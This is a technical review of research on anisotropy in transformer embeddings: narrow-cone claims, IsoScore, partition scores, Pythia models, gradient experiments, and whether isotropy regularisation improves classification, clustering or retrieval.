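The best-known claim based on these measures is that a transformer's vectors fill a narrow cone. Bernas and colleagues open their paper by saying that token or sentence vectors crowd into a cone instead of spreading out, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This began in 2019 as two separate claims. Gao and colleagues made one about the rows of the unembedding matrix, and Ethayarajh made the other about hidden states.

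A cone is defined by directions from the origin, so the average cosine between pairs of vectors is the measure that tests for one. The square root of that average is the vectors' average cosine with the cone's axis, which can be converted to an angle. The first four averages below come from Timkey and van Schijndel and are for the most anisotropic layers of older models. The fifth comes from Machina and Mercer.

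| Cloud | Average pair cosine | Angle to the axis (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 8° |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 20° |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 30° |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 45° |
| Pythia-6.9B, last layer | 0.14 | 68° |

"Narrow" is a fair description of XLNet and GPT-2 at these layers, a doubtful one of BERT and a poor one of Pythia. The word can also mean that a cone covers a small share of the sphere. In high dimensions, almost any departure from uniform directions produces a cone that is narrow in this sense. Pythia-6.9B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all directions are close to 90 degrees from any given axis, and a cone extending 68 degrees from its axis covers less than one part in 10¹³⁰ of the sphere. The angle is therefore more informative than the share of the sphere.

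### Weaker statements that resemble the claim

Some of the theory behind the cone shows only that the vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Many transformers end with layer normalization, which subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies coordinate i by a learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned shift bᵢ. The coordinates zᵢ add up to 0 before the gain and shift, so the output y satisfies

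y₁/g₁ + … + y_d/g_d = b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d

The right-hand side is the same for every token. Gao and colleagues showed that, unless it is zero, all the final hidden states lie on the same side of a plane. But the vectors can lie very close to that plane. If every gain is 1 and every shift is 0.01, each vector is 89.4 degrees from the cone's axis, so the cone is almost as wide as half the space.

A common offset also doesn't imply a narrow cone. Any set of vectors with a nonzero mean has a common offset, and its effect on their directions depends on its size relative to their spread. An offset half as large as the square root of the total variance gives an average pairwise cosine of 0.2 and a typical angle of 63 degrees between a vector and the mean. Reducing that angle to 18 degrees requires an offset six times as large.

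Representations can have concentrated variance without forming a narrow cone, and vice versa. A centred Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions with 99 percent of its variance along one axis has an IsoScore of 0.00003. The typical vector is within 9 degrees of that axis, but the vectors fill two opposite cones, so the average cosine between pairs is 0. Conversely, the vectors in a round ball far from the origin form a narrow cone, but their IsoScore is 1.

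Rudman and colleagues likewise conclude that even highly anisotropic vectors need not form a narrow cone. They argue that a Gaussian ball and a cube both have an IsoScore of 1, so the score does not determine the shape. This shows that isotropic clouds can have different shapes, but the conclusion requires an example of an anisotropic cloud that does not form a narrow cone, such as the two opposite cones.

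The IsoScore paper also lists, as a finding about real models, that contextual vectors do not necessarily occupy a narrow cone. IsoScore can neither confirm nor refute this, because it ignores where the origin is. The high average cosine similarity between vectors in GPT-2's last layer still means that the raw vectors lie in a cone, whatever their covariance matrix.

### What centring removes

Biś and colleagues (2021) proposed that both the unembedding rows and the hidden states form a narrow cone because the vectors drift in a common direction during training. If this drift fully explains the anisotropy, subtracting the mean should restore isotropy, and in their tests it brought the partition score close to 1.

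They trace the drift to the way training updates the unembedding matrix. Let h be a hidden state, p_j the probability that the model gives to word j, and δ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes the rows as follows:

- the correct word's row moves by +δ(1 − p)h, towards the hidden state;
- every other row j moves by −δp_j h, away from it.

Biś and colleagues call this the "common enemy effect". A rare word is almost never the correct one, so training keeps pushing its embedding away from the hidden states. If the hidden states share a direction, the embeddings of all the rare words move the opposite way.

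Machina and Mercer raise three objections. The steps are small when the model is already confident. If the hidden states in a batch point in many directions, their pushes can cancel. And most transformers are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and Adam scales each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients.

The third objection matters more than they suggest, because the steps above cannot create a common offset. The probabilities add up to 1, so the correct row gains exactly what the other rows lose, and the mean of all the rows does not move. Plain gradient descent can still raise the average pairwise cosine if a few frequent words move far in one direction and thousands of rare words move a little in the other. Adam could shift the mean, because it enlarges the steps of rows with small gradients, including those of rare words, and the steps then no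 longer add up to zero. Using the same matrix at the input and output could also shift the mean, because the rows then receive a second set of updates.

Rudman and colleagues reply that centring does not change the covariance matrix, and therefore does not change isotropy as they define it. Both sides are right about the quantity they measure. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, which also removes the cone and most of the shortfall in the partition score.

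Neither result supports the further claim that the centred cloud spreads equally in all directions. The centred partition score is weak evidence for that when the vectors are short, because a centred Gaussian cloud with a total variance of 1 cannot score below exp(−0.5), or 0.61, even if it lies entirely on a line. If the same variance were spread evenly over ten directions, with none in the other 758, the cloud would score 0.95.

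The low IsoScores that Rudman and colleagues found don't settle the question either, because they come from hidden states. Machina and Mercer, who reproduce the scores of Biś and colleagues, list them as scores of unembedding matrices. A model's unembedding matrix could be close to a displaced ball even if its hidden states are not.

### Speech, images and characters

If rare words cause the cone, models without a vocabulary of words should not have one. Godey and colleagues tested this by running a Wikipedia corpus through models that read characters or bytes: CharacterBERT, two versions of CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. They averaged the cosines of random pairs of representations at every layer, and each model had a clearly raised average in at least one layer. Contrary to the rare-word explanation, the models that both read and predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest averages.

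They then tested speech and image models. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Results for image transformers were more mixed. BEiT and DeiT had raised averages in some layers, but ViT's were low in every layer and MiT appeared isotropic. Most convolutional image networks, which do not rely on self-attention, were also isotropic, with ResNet-50 as the exception.

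To show that such averages are not due to chance, Godey and colleagues compared them with cosines between random Gaussian vectors. In 768 dimensions, 95 percent of those cosines are below 0.06. The test is conservative because it compares an average over many pairs with single pairs, which vary more by chance. It clearly shows that the directions are uneven. But an average cosine of 0.2 puts a typical vector about 63 degrees from the mean direction, so the evidence for widespread anisotropy is much stronger than the evidence for widespread narrow cones.

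The title of their paper, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, makes a stronger claim about the cause, based on two experiments. In the first, they took an untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings, fed it 16 sequences of 512 input vectors, and added the same vector to all of them. The output was always slightly more anisotropic than the input. A short added vector made little difference to the attention weights, but as it grew longer, they became sharper, with each token's attention concentrated on fewer others.

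In the second experiment, Godey and colleagues followed the queries and keys of a BERT model through its training checkpoints. In each attention head, the average query and the average key moved away from the origin along nearly the same line. They moved in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention became sharper over the same period. The researchers suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift of queries and keys helps produce it.

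The alignment of the two averages cannot do that on its own. Write a query as q₀ + u and a key as k₀ + v, where q₀ and k₀ are the averages and u and v the deviations from them. The attention score is then

q·k = q₀·k₀ + u·k₀ + q₀·v + u·v

For a given query, the softmax compares the scores of different keys. The first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel, and the first is the product that grows when the averages align. Only q₀·v and u·v can sharpen attention. A longer average query increases the differences in q₀·v, which would explain the result with the untrained block. It makes all tokens give more weight to the same few keys, regardless of how their individual queries differ.

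Calling anisotropy "inherent" therefore goes further than the evidence. Godey and colleagues write that they correlate factors without identifying causes, and that they have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Their sample also includes a transformer, MiT, whose representations are not anisotropic.

### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* offers as counterexamples the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. Their unembedding matrices have partition scores of at least 0.73, well above those of earlier models. In the last layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, random pairs of hidden states have an average cosine of 0.14, while occurrences of the same token average 0.50. The hidden states therefore cluster clearly by token without all lying in a narrow cone.

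The two papers' results mostly agree, although their titles contradict each other. In the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the average cosine is high in the middle layers, especially in the larger model, and drops sharply only in the last transformer layer and the final normalization. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if some of its layers are, so they would count Pythia-6.9B. Machina and Mercer refute the narrower belief that training to predict words must leave the output layer's representations in a cone. Their 410-million-parameter model is a better counterexample to the broad claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, since they describe its cosines as fairly low in most layers.

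The small Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, behave as the older theory predicts. Their average cosine similarity is low in the middle layers and rises suddenly at the end, and only their unembedding rows form the expected cone in a two-dimensional plot. However, the unembedding matrix of the 70-million-parameter model lost isotropy at first, regained some, and then lost it again from about a third of the way through training until it was almost completely anisotropic, which does not fit a steady drift.

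Machina and Mercer suspect that the large models are isotropic partly because they have separate input and output matrices. However, GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate matrices and a very similar design, but scores clearly lower on isotropy. They also mention a later model that has separate matrices and poor isotropy, although it does not end with layer normalization. The cause remains open without an experiment that changes only whether the matrices are separate.

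They also write that using several measures allows a "more confident conclusion" when all of them agree. How much confidence the agreement adds depends on whether the measures could have disagreed. Besides the average cosine and the partition score, they examine the final layer normalization, where the large Pythia models have small shifts relative to their gains. All three respond to the mean offset:

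- The average cosine of the hidden states rises with the offset relative to the total variance.
- The partition score of short rows falls mainly because of their offset, and centring brings the large Pythia models close to 1.
- The shift in the normalization is itself an offset, added to every final hidden state.

The agreement is still informative because the measures describe different objects. The first and third concern hidden states and the second concerns the unembedding matrix, so together they indicate that neither cloud is far from the origin. But except in an extreme case, none of them could have detected whether the variance around the mean was concentrated in a few directions. Adding IsoScore or the participation ratio would have tested for this.

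The partition score does not determine the width of the cone. If the estimate from eigenvectors is close to exp(−m), where m is the mean offset, a score of 0.73 means an offset of 0.31. That offset puts rows of length 1 at about 72 degrees from the mean and rows of length 0.4 at about 38 degrees. The average cosine of the unembedding rows would have shown directly whether they lie in a narrow cone.

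Falcon-7B is the only model in the comparison whose partition score barely improves with centring, so a common offset cannot be the main reason its score is low. Its rows may vary much more along some axes than others, or they may be long enough that a slight unevenness lowers the score. A plot of the matrix along its two main directions shows an odd structure that centring does not change, so the matrix can't usefully be described as a ball shifted away from the origin.

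In the same kind of plot, the rows of the large Pythia models form an X near the origin, whereas a round Gaussian cloud would look like a disc. The four arms of an X can balance so that the variance is equal along both axes and the partition function is nearly constant, much as it is for the corners of a square. Rows can therefore have a high partition score after centring even when they are clearly concentrated in some directions.

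### Pythia's variance

Measures of variance suggest that Pythia's activations are far from isotropic in the third sense. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compares nineteen encoders and reports a participation ratio of 13 for Pythia-410M. The model has 1,024 dimensions, so its IsoScore is about 0.012. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the top component's share of the variance in Pythia-2.8B grew during training before levelling off.

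Bernas and colleagues report similar evidence in an appendix. They took activations at 32 checkpoints from the feed-forward layers of Pythia-410M, which process each token separately between attention steps. They then decomposed the activations into 600 "concept" directions and computed the spectrum in that concept space. The table shows the beginning and end of the period they covered.

| Layer of Pythia-410M | Effective rank, steps 10,000–22,000 | Effective rank, steps 126,000–138,000 | Components for 70% of the variance, at the end |
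|---|---|---|---|
| First | 141.5 | 128.0 | 96 |
| Middle | 261.4 | 204.4 | more than 100 |
| Last | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1 |

One component holds 70 percent of the variance in the last layer, which limits the participation ratio to about 2 and makes the layer look extremely anisotropic. The small sample of 100 short passages per checkpoint is unlikely to be the reason, because small samples cannot reduce a broad spectrum to two effective dimensions.

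None of these figures comes from the cloud in which Machina and Mercer found low cosines. The encoder comparison uses one vector per sentence, and Bernas and colleagues measured activations before the final layer normalization, whose gains can shrink a dominant coordinate. The decomposition into concepts may also alter the spectrum. The figures make it doubtful that Pythia's final hidden states have even variance, but computing IsoScore on those states would settle the question. The unembedding matrix needs the same test, since the X-shaped plots are only a hint.

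### Anisotropy in the gradients

Bernas and colleagues' main experiment uses gradients to test whether training strengthens the directions in which the activations already vary. Gradients determine how each weight changes during training. The experiment covers ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each layer and each of 24 chosen tokens, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the token's activations from early checkpoints, subtract their mean, and keep the 4 to 12 principal components with the most variance.
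2. At checkpoints from both the first and the last 30 percent of training, multiply each centred activation by the error signal that reaches the layer's output, and add up the products to form a gradient matrix.
3. Compare how much of the gradient's squared size falls within the chosen directions with how much falls within the same number of directions at right angles to them.
4. Remove the chosen directions from the gradient matrix and see whether its IsoScore\* rises.

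The chosen directions usually received far more of the gradient than the others, often at least ten times as much. For the input to the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio was 20.6 in the first 30 percent of training and 1.6 in the last 30 percent. Removing the chosen directions usually raised IsoScore\* more than removing the others. Bernas and colleagues conclude that anisotropy forms mostly early in training, when the gradients reinforce directions that are already strong.

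Part of this result follows from how the gradient matrix is built. The matrix is a sum of error signals multiplied by centred activations, so directions in which the activations vary a lot automatically receive a large share of it. If the error signals were random noise, independent of the activations, the expected ratio in step 3 would equal the ratio of the activations' variances. The comparison directions match the chosen ones in number but not in variance. Shuffling the error signals among the tokens would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for this difference in variance.

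Bernas and colleagues point out a limitation of IsoScore\*. It depends only on the eigenvalues, so it doesn't show which directions hold the variance. It can also fall when the dominant directions are removed. In their example, the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. The first two directions hold 99 percent of the variance, but removing them lowers the score because one of the two remaining eigenvalues is 1,000 times the other. This is one reason they also compare the size of the gradient in each set of directions.

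The experiment cannot show whether hidden states lie in a cone, because its first step subtracts the mean. The paper introduces anisotropy as a narrow cone with high cosines, but then studies it as uneven variance in gradients. Its account of when anisotropy develops may not apply to the mean's offset from the origin either. In Pythia-410M, the last layer's variance is already concentrated in a few directions in the first checkpoints examined, whereas Machina and Mercer found that the unembedding matrix of Pythia-70M became more isotropic for about the first third of training and collapsed only after that. The two results come from different models and different sets of vectors, but they are consistent with the offset and the concentration of variance developing at different times.

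## Does more isotropy improve performance?

Many researchers have treated anisotropy as a defect and expected that correcting it would improve a model. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed penalizing a high average cosine during training and reported modest gains. Mu and Viswanath found that subtracting the mean from static word vectors and removing the top principal components improved results on word similarity, sentence similarity and word analogies. Later studies removed top components from the hidden states of language models and reported gains, mostly on word similarity.

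These results don't show which kind of isotropy helped, because the methods change different properties. A cosine penalty acts on directions from the origin, subtracting the mean removes the offset from the origin, and removing top components changes the covariance spectrum. Mu and Viswanath did the last two together.

### A penalty for each measure

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff compared two penalties while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three related models that read whole sentences at once. The first penalty follows Gao and colleagues. For the M last-layer vectors in a batch, rescaled to length 1 and written û, the training loss becomes

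task loss + λ · (1/M²) · (sum of ûᵢ·ûⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j)

Like the average cosine itself, the term after λ depends only on the length of the mean unit vector.

The second penalty uses IsoScore\*, the trainable variant of IsoScore, computed on the hidden states of all layers:

task loss + λ · (1 − IsoScore\*)

A positive λ pushes the variance to be more even, and a negative λ pushes it to be less even. Rudman and Eickhoff tried three positive and three negative values on nine tasks, each with four settings of the shrinkage weight ζ. The best λ was negative for all 27 combinations of model and task.

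The table gives some of the scores, with the standard deviation over five training runs. The score is a correlation times 100 for STS-B, F1 (which measures overlap with the correct answer) for SQuAD, and accuracy for the others.

| Model and task | No penalty | IsoScore\* lowered | Cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 90.28 ± 0.42 | 91.41 ± 0.43 | 90.91 ± 0.25 |
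| ALBERT, RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71.34 ± 0.81 | 72.56 ± 1.29 | 65.99 ± 1.81 |
| BERT, SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | 50.00 ± 0.28 | 50.64 ± 0.34 | 49.44 ± 0.18 |
| BERT, SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87.02 ± 0.11 | 87.76 ± 0.11 | 86.89 ± 0.14 |
| DistilBERT, STS-B (rate sentence similarity) | 84.75 ± 0.26 | 85.28 ± 0.11 | 84.41 ± 0.08 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 87.40 ± 0.34 | 86.25 ± 0.32 | 86.68 ± 0.19 |

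Lowering IsoScore\* gave better task performance than no penalty in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, worse performance in five and the same in one. Most differences are small. Seven gains and one loss exceed the sum of the two conditions' standard deviations, which is a strict test for averages of five runs. Eleven gains and one loss exceed two standard errors. SST-5 is the only task on which all three models pass the strict test.

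The average gain was about 0.35 points, and part of it may come from the search for good settings. The search covered twelve settings with a negative λ but only one without a penalty. Even if all twelve were no better than using no penalty, the best of them would be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations of a run higher by chance, or roughly 0.3 points here. This estimate assumes that the settings were chosen on the same runs that the table reports and that their errors were independent. The evidence that raising isotropy hurts is stronger than the evidence that lowering it helps, because if all settings were equally good, the best score would have come from a positive λ about half the time.

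The benefit also depends on the shrinkage parameter ζ. On RTE, turning shrinkage off lowered ALBERT's score by 3.85 percent and BERT's by 6.19 percent from their best values, which put both below the models without a penalty.

Rudman and Eickhoff relate their result to research on the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which found that uneven noise helps training escape poor solutions. But that noise affects the updates to a model's weights, so its isotropy is a property of those updates rather than of the model's representations. They also found that raising IsoScore\* raised the intrinsic dimension of sentence vectors. This is more closely connected to their result, since several studies associate low intrinsic dimension in late layers with better performance.

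Rudman and Eickhoff's experiment doesn't show how a model with an isotropic last layer would perform, because a positive λ mainly changed the early layers and left the late ones highly anisotropic. Fine-tuning also allows only a few training steps to reorganize a pretrained model, so they suggest applying the penalty during pretraining.

### What the cosine penalty tested

The cosine penalty lowered scores in 20 of the 27 combinations. ALBERT had the largest losses, 5.4 points on RTE and 5.0 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Making directions cancel did not help these models either, although Rudman and Eickhoff tried only one strength of this penalty.

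The penalty moved the mean of the activations towards zero, mostly along one coordinate. After fine-tuning with it on SST-2, a two-class sentiment task, the last layers of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT had IsoScore\* values of 0.004, 0.007 and 0.007. In 768 dimensions, these correspond to participation ratios of about 4 to 6, so the variance was still far from even. The paper doesn't report these values without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty changed the variance. Gains or losses from a cosine penalty are therefore not evidence about isotropy in the covariance sense.

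### Classes and even variance

Mickus and Attieh argue mathematically that classification should favour anisotropy. They use the silhouette score to measure how well classes form clusters. A point's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its class and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other class. The score approaches 1 when classes are tight and far apart.

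Their argument has three steps:

1. A high silhouette requires small distances within classes and large distances between them.
2. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the vector of variances and the all-ones vector. The numerator of that cosine is the total variance, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances over all pairs of points.
3. Maximizing isotropy therefore means making all distances large, including those within classes, which contradicts the first step.

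The third step leaves out the denominator of the cosine, as Mickus and Attieh acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. Without the denominator, the quantity no longer measures isotropy, since doubling every vector quadruples the total variance but leaves IsoScore unchanged.

Perfectly clustered representations can also be perfectly isotropic by IsoScore. Suppose three equal-sized classes in the plane each collapse to a single point, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The silhouette score is 1 because every point coincides with the rest of its class. The variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 horizontally and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 vertically, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so IsoScore is also 1.

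The same holds in d dimensions for d + 1 equally large classes at the corners of a regular simplex. A linear classifier can use the corners as its class vectors. If the corners are at distance r from the centre, a point's dot product is r² with its own corner and −r²/d with every other corner, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

Tight class clusters conflict with isotropy when there are few classes. If each of k classes shrinks to a point, the points span at most k − 1 dimensions, and IsoScore cannot exceed (k − 2)/(d − 1). With d = 768, this limit is 0 for two classes, 0.004 for five and 0.13 for 100. SST-2 has two classes and SST-5 has five, so a model that clustered the classes tightly in either task would have strongly anisotropic representations.

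For classes that do not shrink to points, let B be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between class centres. If this part is spread evenly over k − 1 axes, and the variance within classes evenly over all d axes, then

1/PR = B²/(k − 1) + (1 − B²)/d

With five classes and B = 0.5 in 768 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 16 and IsoScore is 0.02. With 769 classes, IsoScore is 1 for every value of B.

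A classifier can be accurate without tight clusters. Suppose two round Gaussian classes in 768 dimensions have a variance of 1 along each axis and centres 10 apart. A linear classifier would make about one mistake in 3.5 million points. But two points in the same class are typically 39.2 apart and two points in different classes 40.4 apart, so the silhouette is only about 0.03. The pooled points have an IsoScore of 0.57, far above the values found in language models. Mickus and Attieh argue that linear classifiers require clusters, but their argument concerns the optimum of a training objective, at which each class collapses to a point. A model can classify well long before it reaches that optimum.

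Their experiments on tasks with few classes support the argument. They trained existing sentence and word vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 updates on four tasks. In every case the silhouette rose and IsoScore fell. The linear correlation between the two was −0.81 for positive and negative film reviews, −0.88 for inference between sentences, −0.95 for parts of speech and −0.98 for broad categories of meaning. When they repeated the experiment with three sentence encoders on eight other tasks, the correlations were between −0.84 and −0.94.

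These correlations compare successive steps of the same training run. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will have a rank correlation near −1, so the values confirm the direction of the change but are little evidence of how strongly one quantity constrains the other. The sentence tasks also had only two or three classes, and the limit on IsoScore is most severe when there are so few.

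Mickus and Attieh use the conflict to explain why earlier results disagree. More isotropy tended to help tasks that rank items by degree of similarity, such as search and matching sentences across languages, but not classification. The ranking tasks may have benefited because clusters cause jumps in cosine similarity. Mickus and Attieh note one exception, a study in which enforcing isotropy hurt models fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity. They have no full theory of tasks other than classification.

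### Finding topics without labels

Ait-Saada and Nadif tested whether isotropy helps an algorithm sort documents into topics. They used five collections with 3 to 14 topics each, and took vectors from either the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa or the average of all layers. They compared the raw vectors with three versions reduced to ten dimensions. The first kept the top principal components, the second also whitened them, and the third used UMAP, a method that tries to preserve each point's nearest neighbours.

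Whitening produced the most isotropic vectors and improved the clusters. UMAP usually made the vectors less isotropic but improved the clusters even more. Plain principal components lowered isotropy but performed about as well as the raw vectors. Across all 80 combinations, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality lay between −0.15 and 0.07, and none was significant.

All three of their isotropy measures, the average cosine and two based on the partition function, depend on the mean offset. One of their two clustering algorithms, k-means, groups points by the distances between them, so shifting the whole cloud changes its isotropy scores but not its clusters. UMAP also uses only distances, so the position of its layout relative to the origin is arbitrary. A correlation near 0 is therefore unsurprising for k-means.

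The result for the other algorithm, spherical k-means, is more informative because that algorithm compares directions from the origin, so an offset could harm it. Its correlations were also close to 0. But pooling the 80 combinations can hide real effects, because whitening and UMAP both helped while moving isotropy in opposite directions, and the five collections differ in difficulty.

The study did not measure variance, so it cannot confirm or refute the conflict between forming clusters and spreading variance evenly. Mickus and Attieh cite it as finding that high anisotropy produces good clusters, but only its UMAP results fit that description.

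### Search engines and altered queries

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of isotropy directly in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The models they studied turn queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. They altered the queries in five ways, such as misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms, and measured how much the quality of the top ten results fell. They also tested corpus poisoning, an attack that adds documents designed to appear in many searches.

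They correlated these weaknesses with the average cosine and the IsoScore of the document vectors across seven retrievers. The table shows some of the results for three collections of questions. A positive correlation means retrievers with higher values of the measure tended to be more vulnerable.

| Measure and disturbance | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
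| Average cosine, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| IsoScore, corpus poisoning | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Whether isotropy appears to help depends on the measure. Retrievers with a higher average cosine, meaning less isotropic directions, were less robust to misspellings and synonyms in queries. Retrievers with a higher IsoScore, meaning more even variance, tended to be easier to poison, though none of these correlations was significant. IsoScore showed no consistent relationship with robustness to altered queries.

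With seven retrievers, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation of 0.65 with IsoScore has a 95 percent interval from about −0.20 to 0.94, so a strong relation remains possible. The correlations with average cosine are more convincing because they recur across collections, but they all come from the same seven models.

Li and colleagues then tested whether lowering the average cosine makes a retriever more robust. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model with a cosine penalty on its document vectors. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, but search quality did not change. The model did not become consistently better at handling altered queries.

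A shared offset can raise every cosine while leaving the ranking largely intact, which would explain why such a large change had little effect. The correlation across retrievers may have a common cause, such as training methods that affect both robustness and average cosine. Li and colleagues recommend using average cosine as a warning sign rather than a training target.

### Loss in 108 small models

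Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the amount of text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They compared the geometry of each unembedding matrix with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

The first two columns of the table give rank correlations with loss, before and after controlling for the training settings. The other columns describe three individual models of different sizes. The last row uses what the paper calls IsoScore. Its values probably come from the original formula, not the entropy formula that the paper prints.

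| Measure | Correlation with loss | After controls | 4M model | 28M model | 75M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, share of maximum | −0.70 | −0.26 | 49% | 74% | 85% |
| Average cosine | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Partition score | −0.24 | −0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| IsoScore | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Before the controls, more isotropy goes with lower loss in all four correlations. The correlations differ in strength largely because the measures vary differently with model size. From the smallest of the three models to the largest, loss falls from 6.68 to 4.62, effective rank rises and average cosine falls, so size alone would produce strong correlations for both measures.

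The partition score and IsoScore both fall with size, which weakens their negative correlations with loss. Other settings must outweigh this effect. For example, more training text raised the partition score and lowered the loss.

IsoScore falls with model size partly because the 4M model has 64 dimensions and the 75M model has 768. If the scores follow the original formula, the participation ratio rises from about 12 to 62 while IsoScore halves.

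Little of the relation remains after controlling for the settings. The correlation with average cosine changes sign, and the one with IsoScore disappears. For effective rank, the paper reports a correlation of −0.26 in one table and −0.13 in another. The partition score still has the strongest correlation, but adding it to a model that predicts loss from model size, computing power and amount of text explains at most 3 percent more of the variation.

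The result depends on which cloud of vectors is measured as well as on the measure. For the last layer's hidden states, a higher effective rank went with a higher loss, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to −0.01 after a linear adjustment for model size and amount of text, so it also seems to reflect size. A second adjustment, based on a standard scaling law, left it at 0.73, probably because the law fit poorly. A law that captured the effect of size should remove at least as much of the correlation as a straight line does.

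Individual training settings can affect geometry and performance differently. As batch size increased, effective rank rose steadily, but loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, although the smallest models predicted text best with weak decay. Low effective rank did hurt some of those models later, when Kulkarni and colleagues stored their weights at lower precision and their loss rose sharply.

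The closest thing to a direct test is their comparison of models that use one matrix for both input and output with models that use two. Machina and Mercer had suspected that separate matrices help make the large Pythia models isotropic, but in these much smaller models, sharing made the unembedding matrix more isotropic by all four measures. Sharing raised the loss from 6.68 to 6.78 in the 4M model and from 4.97 to 5.00 in the 28M model, but lowered it from 4.62 to 4.59 in the 75M model.
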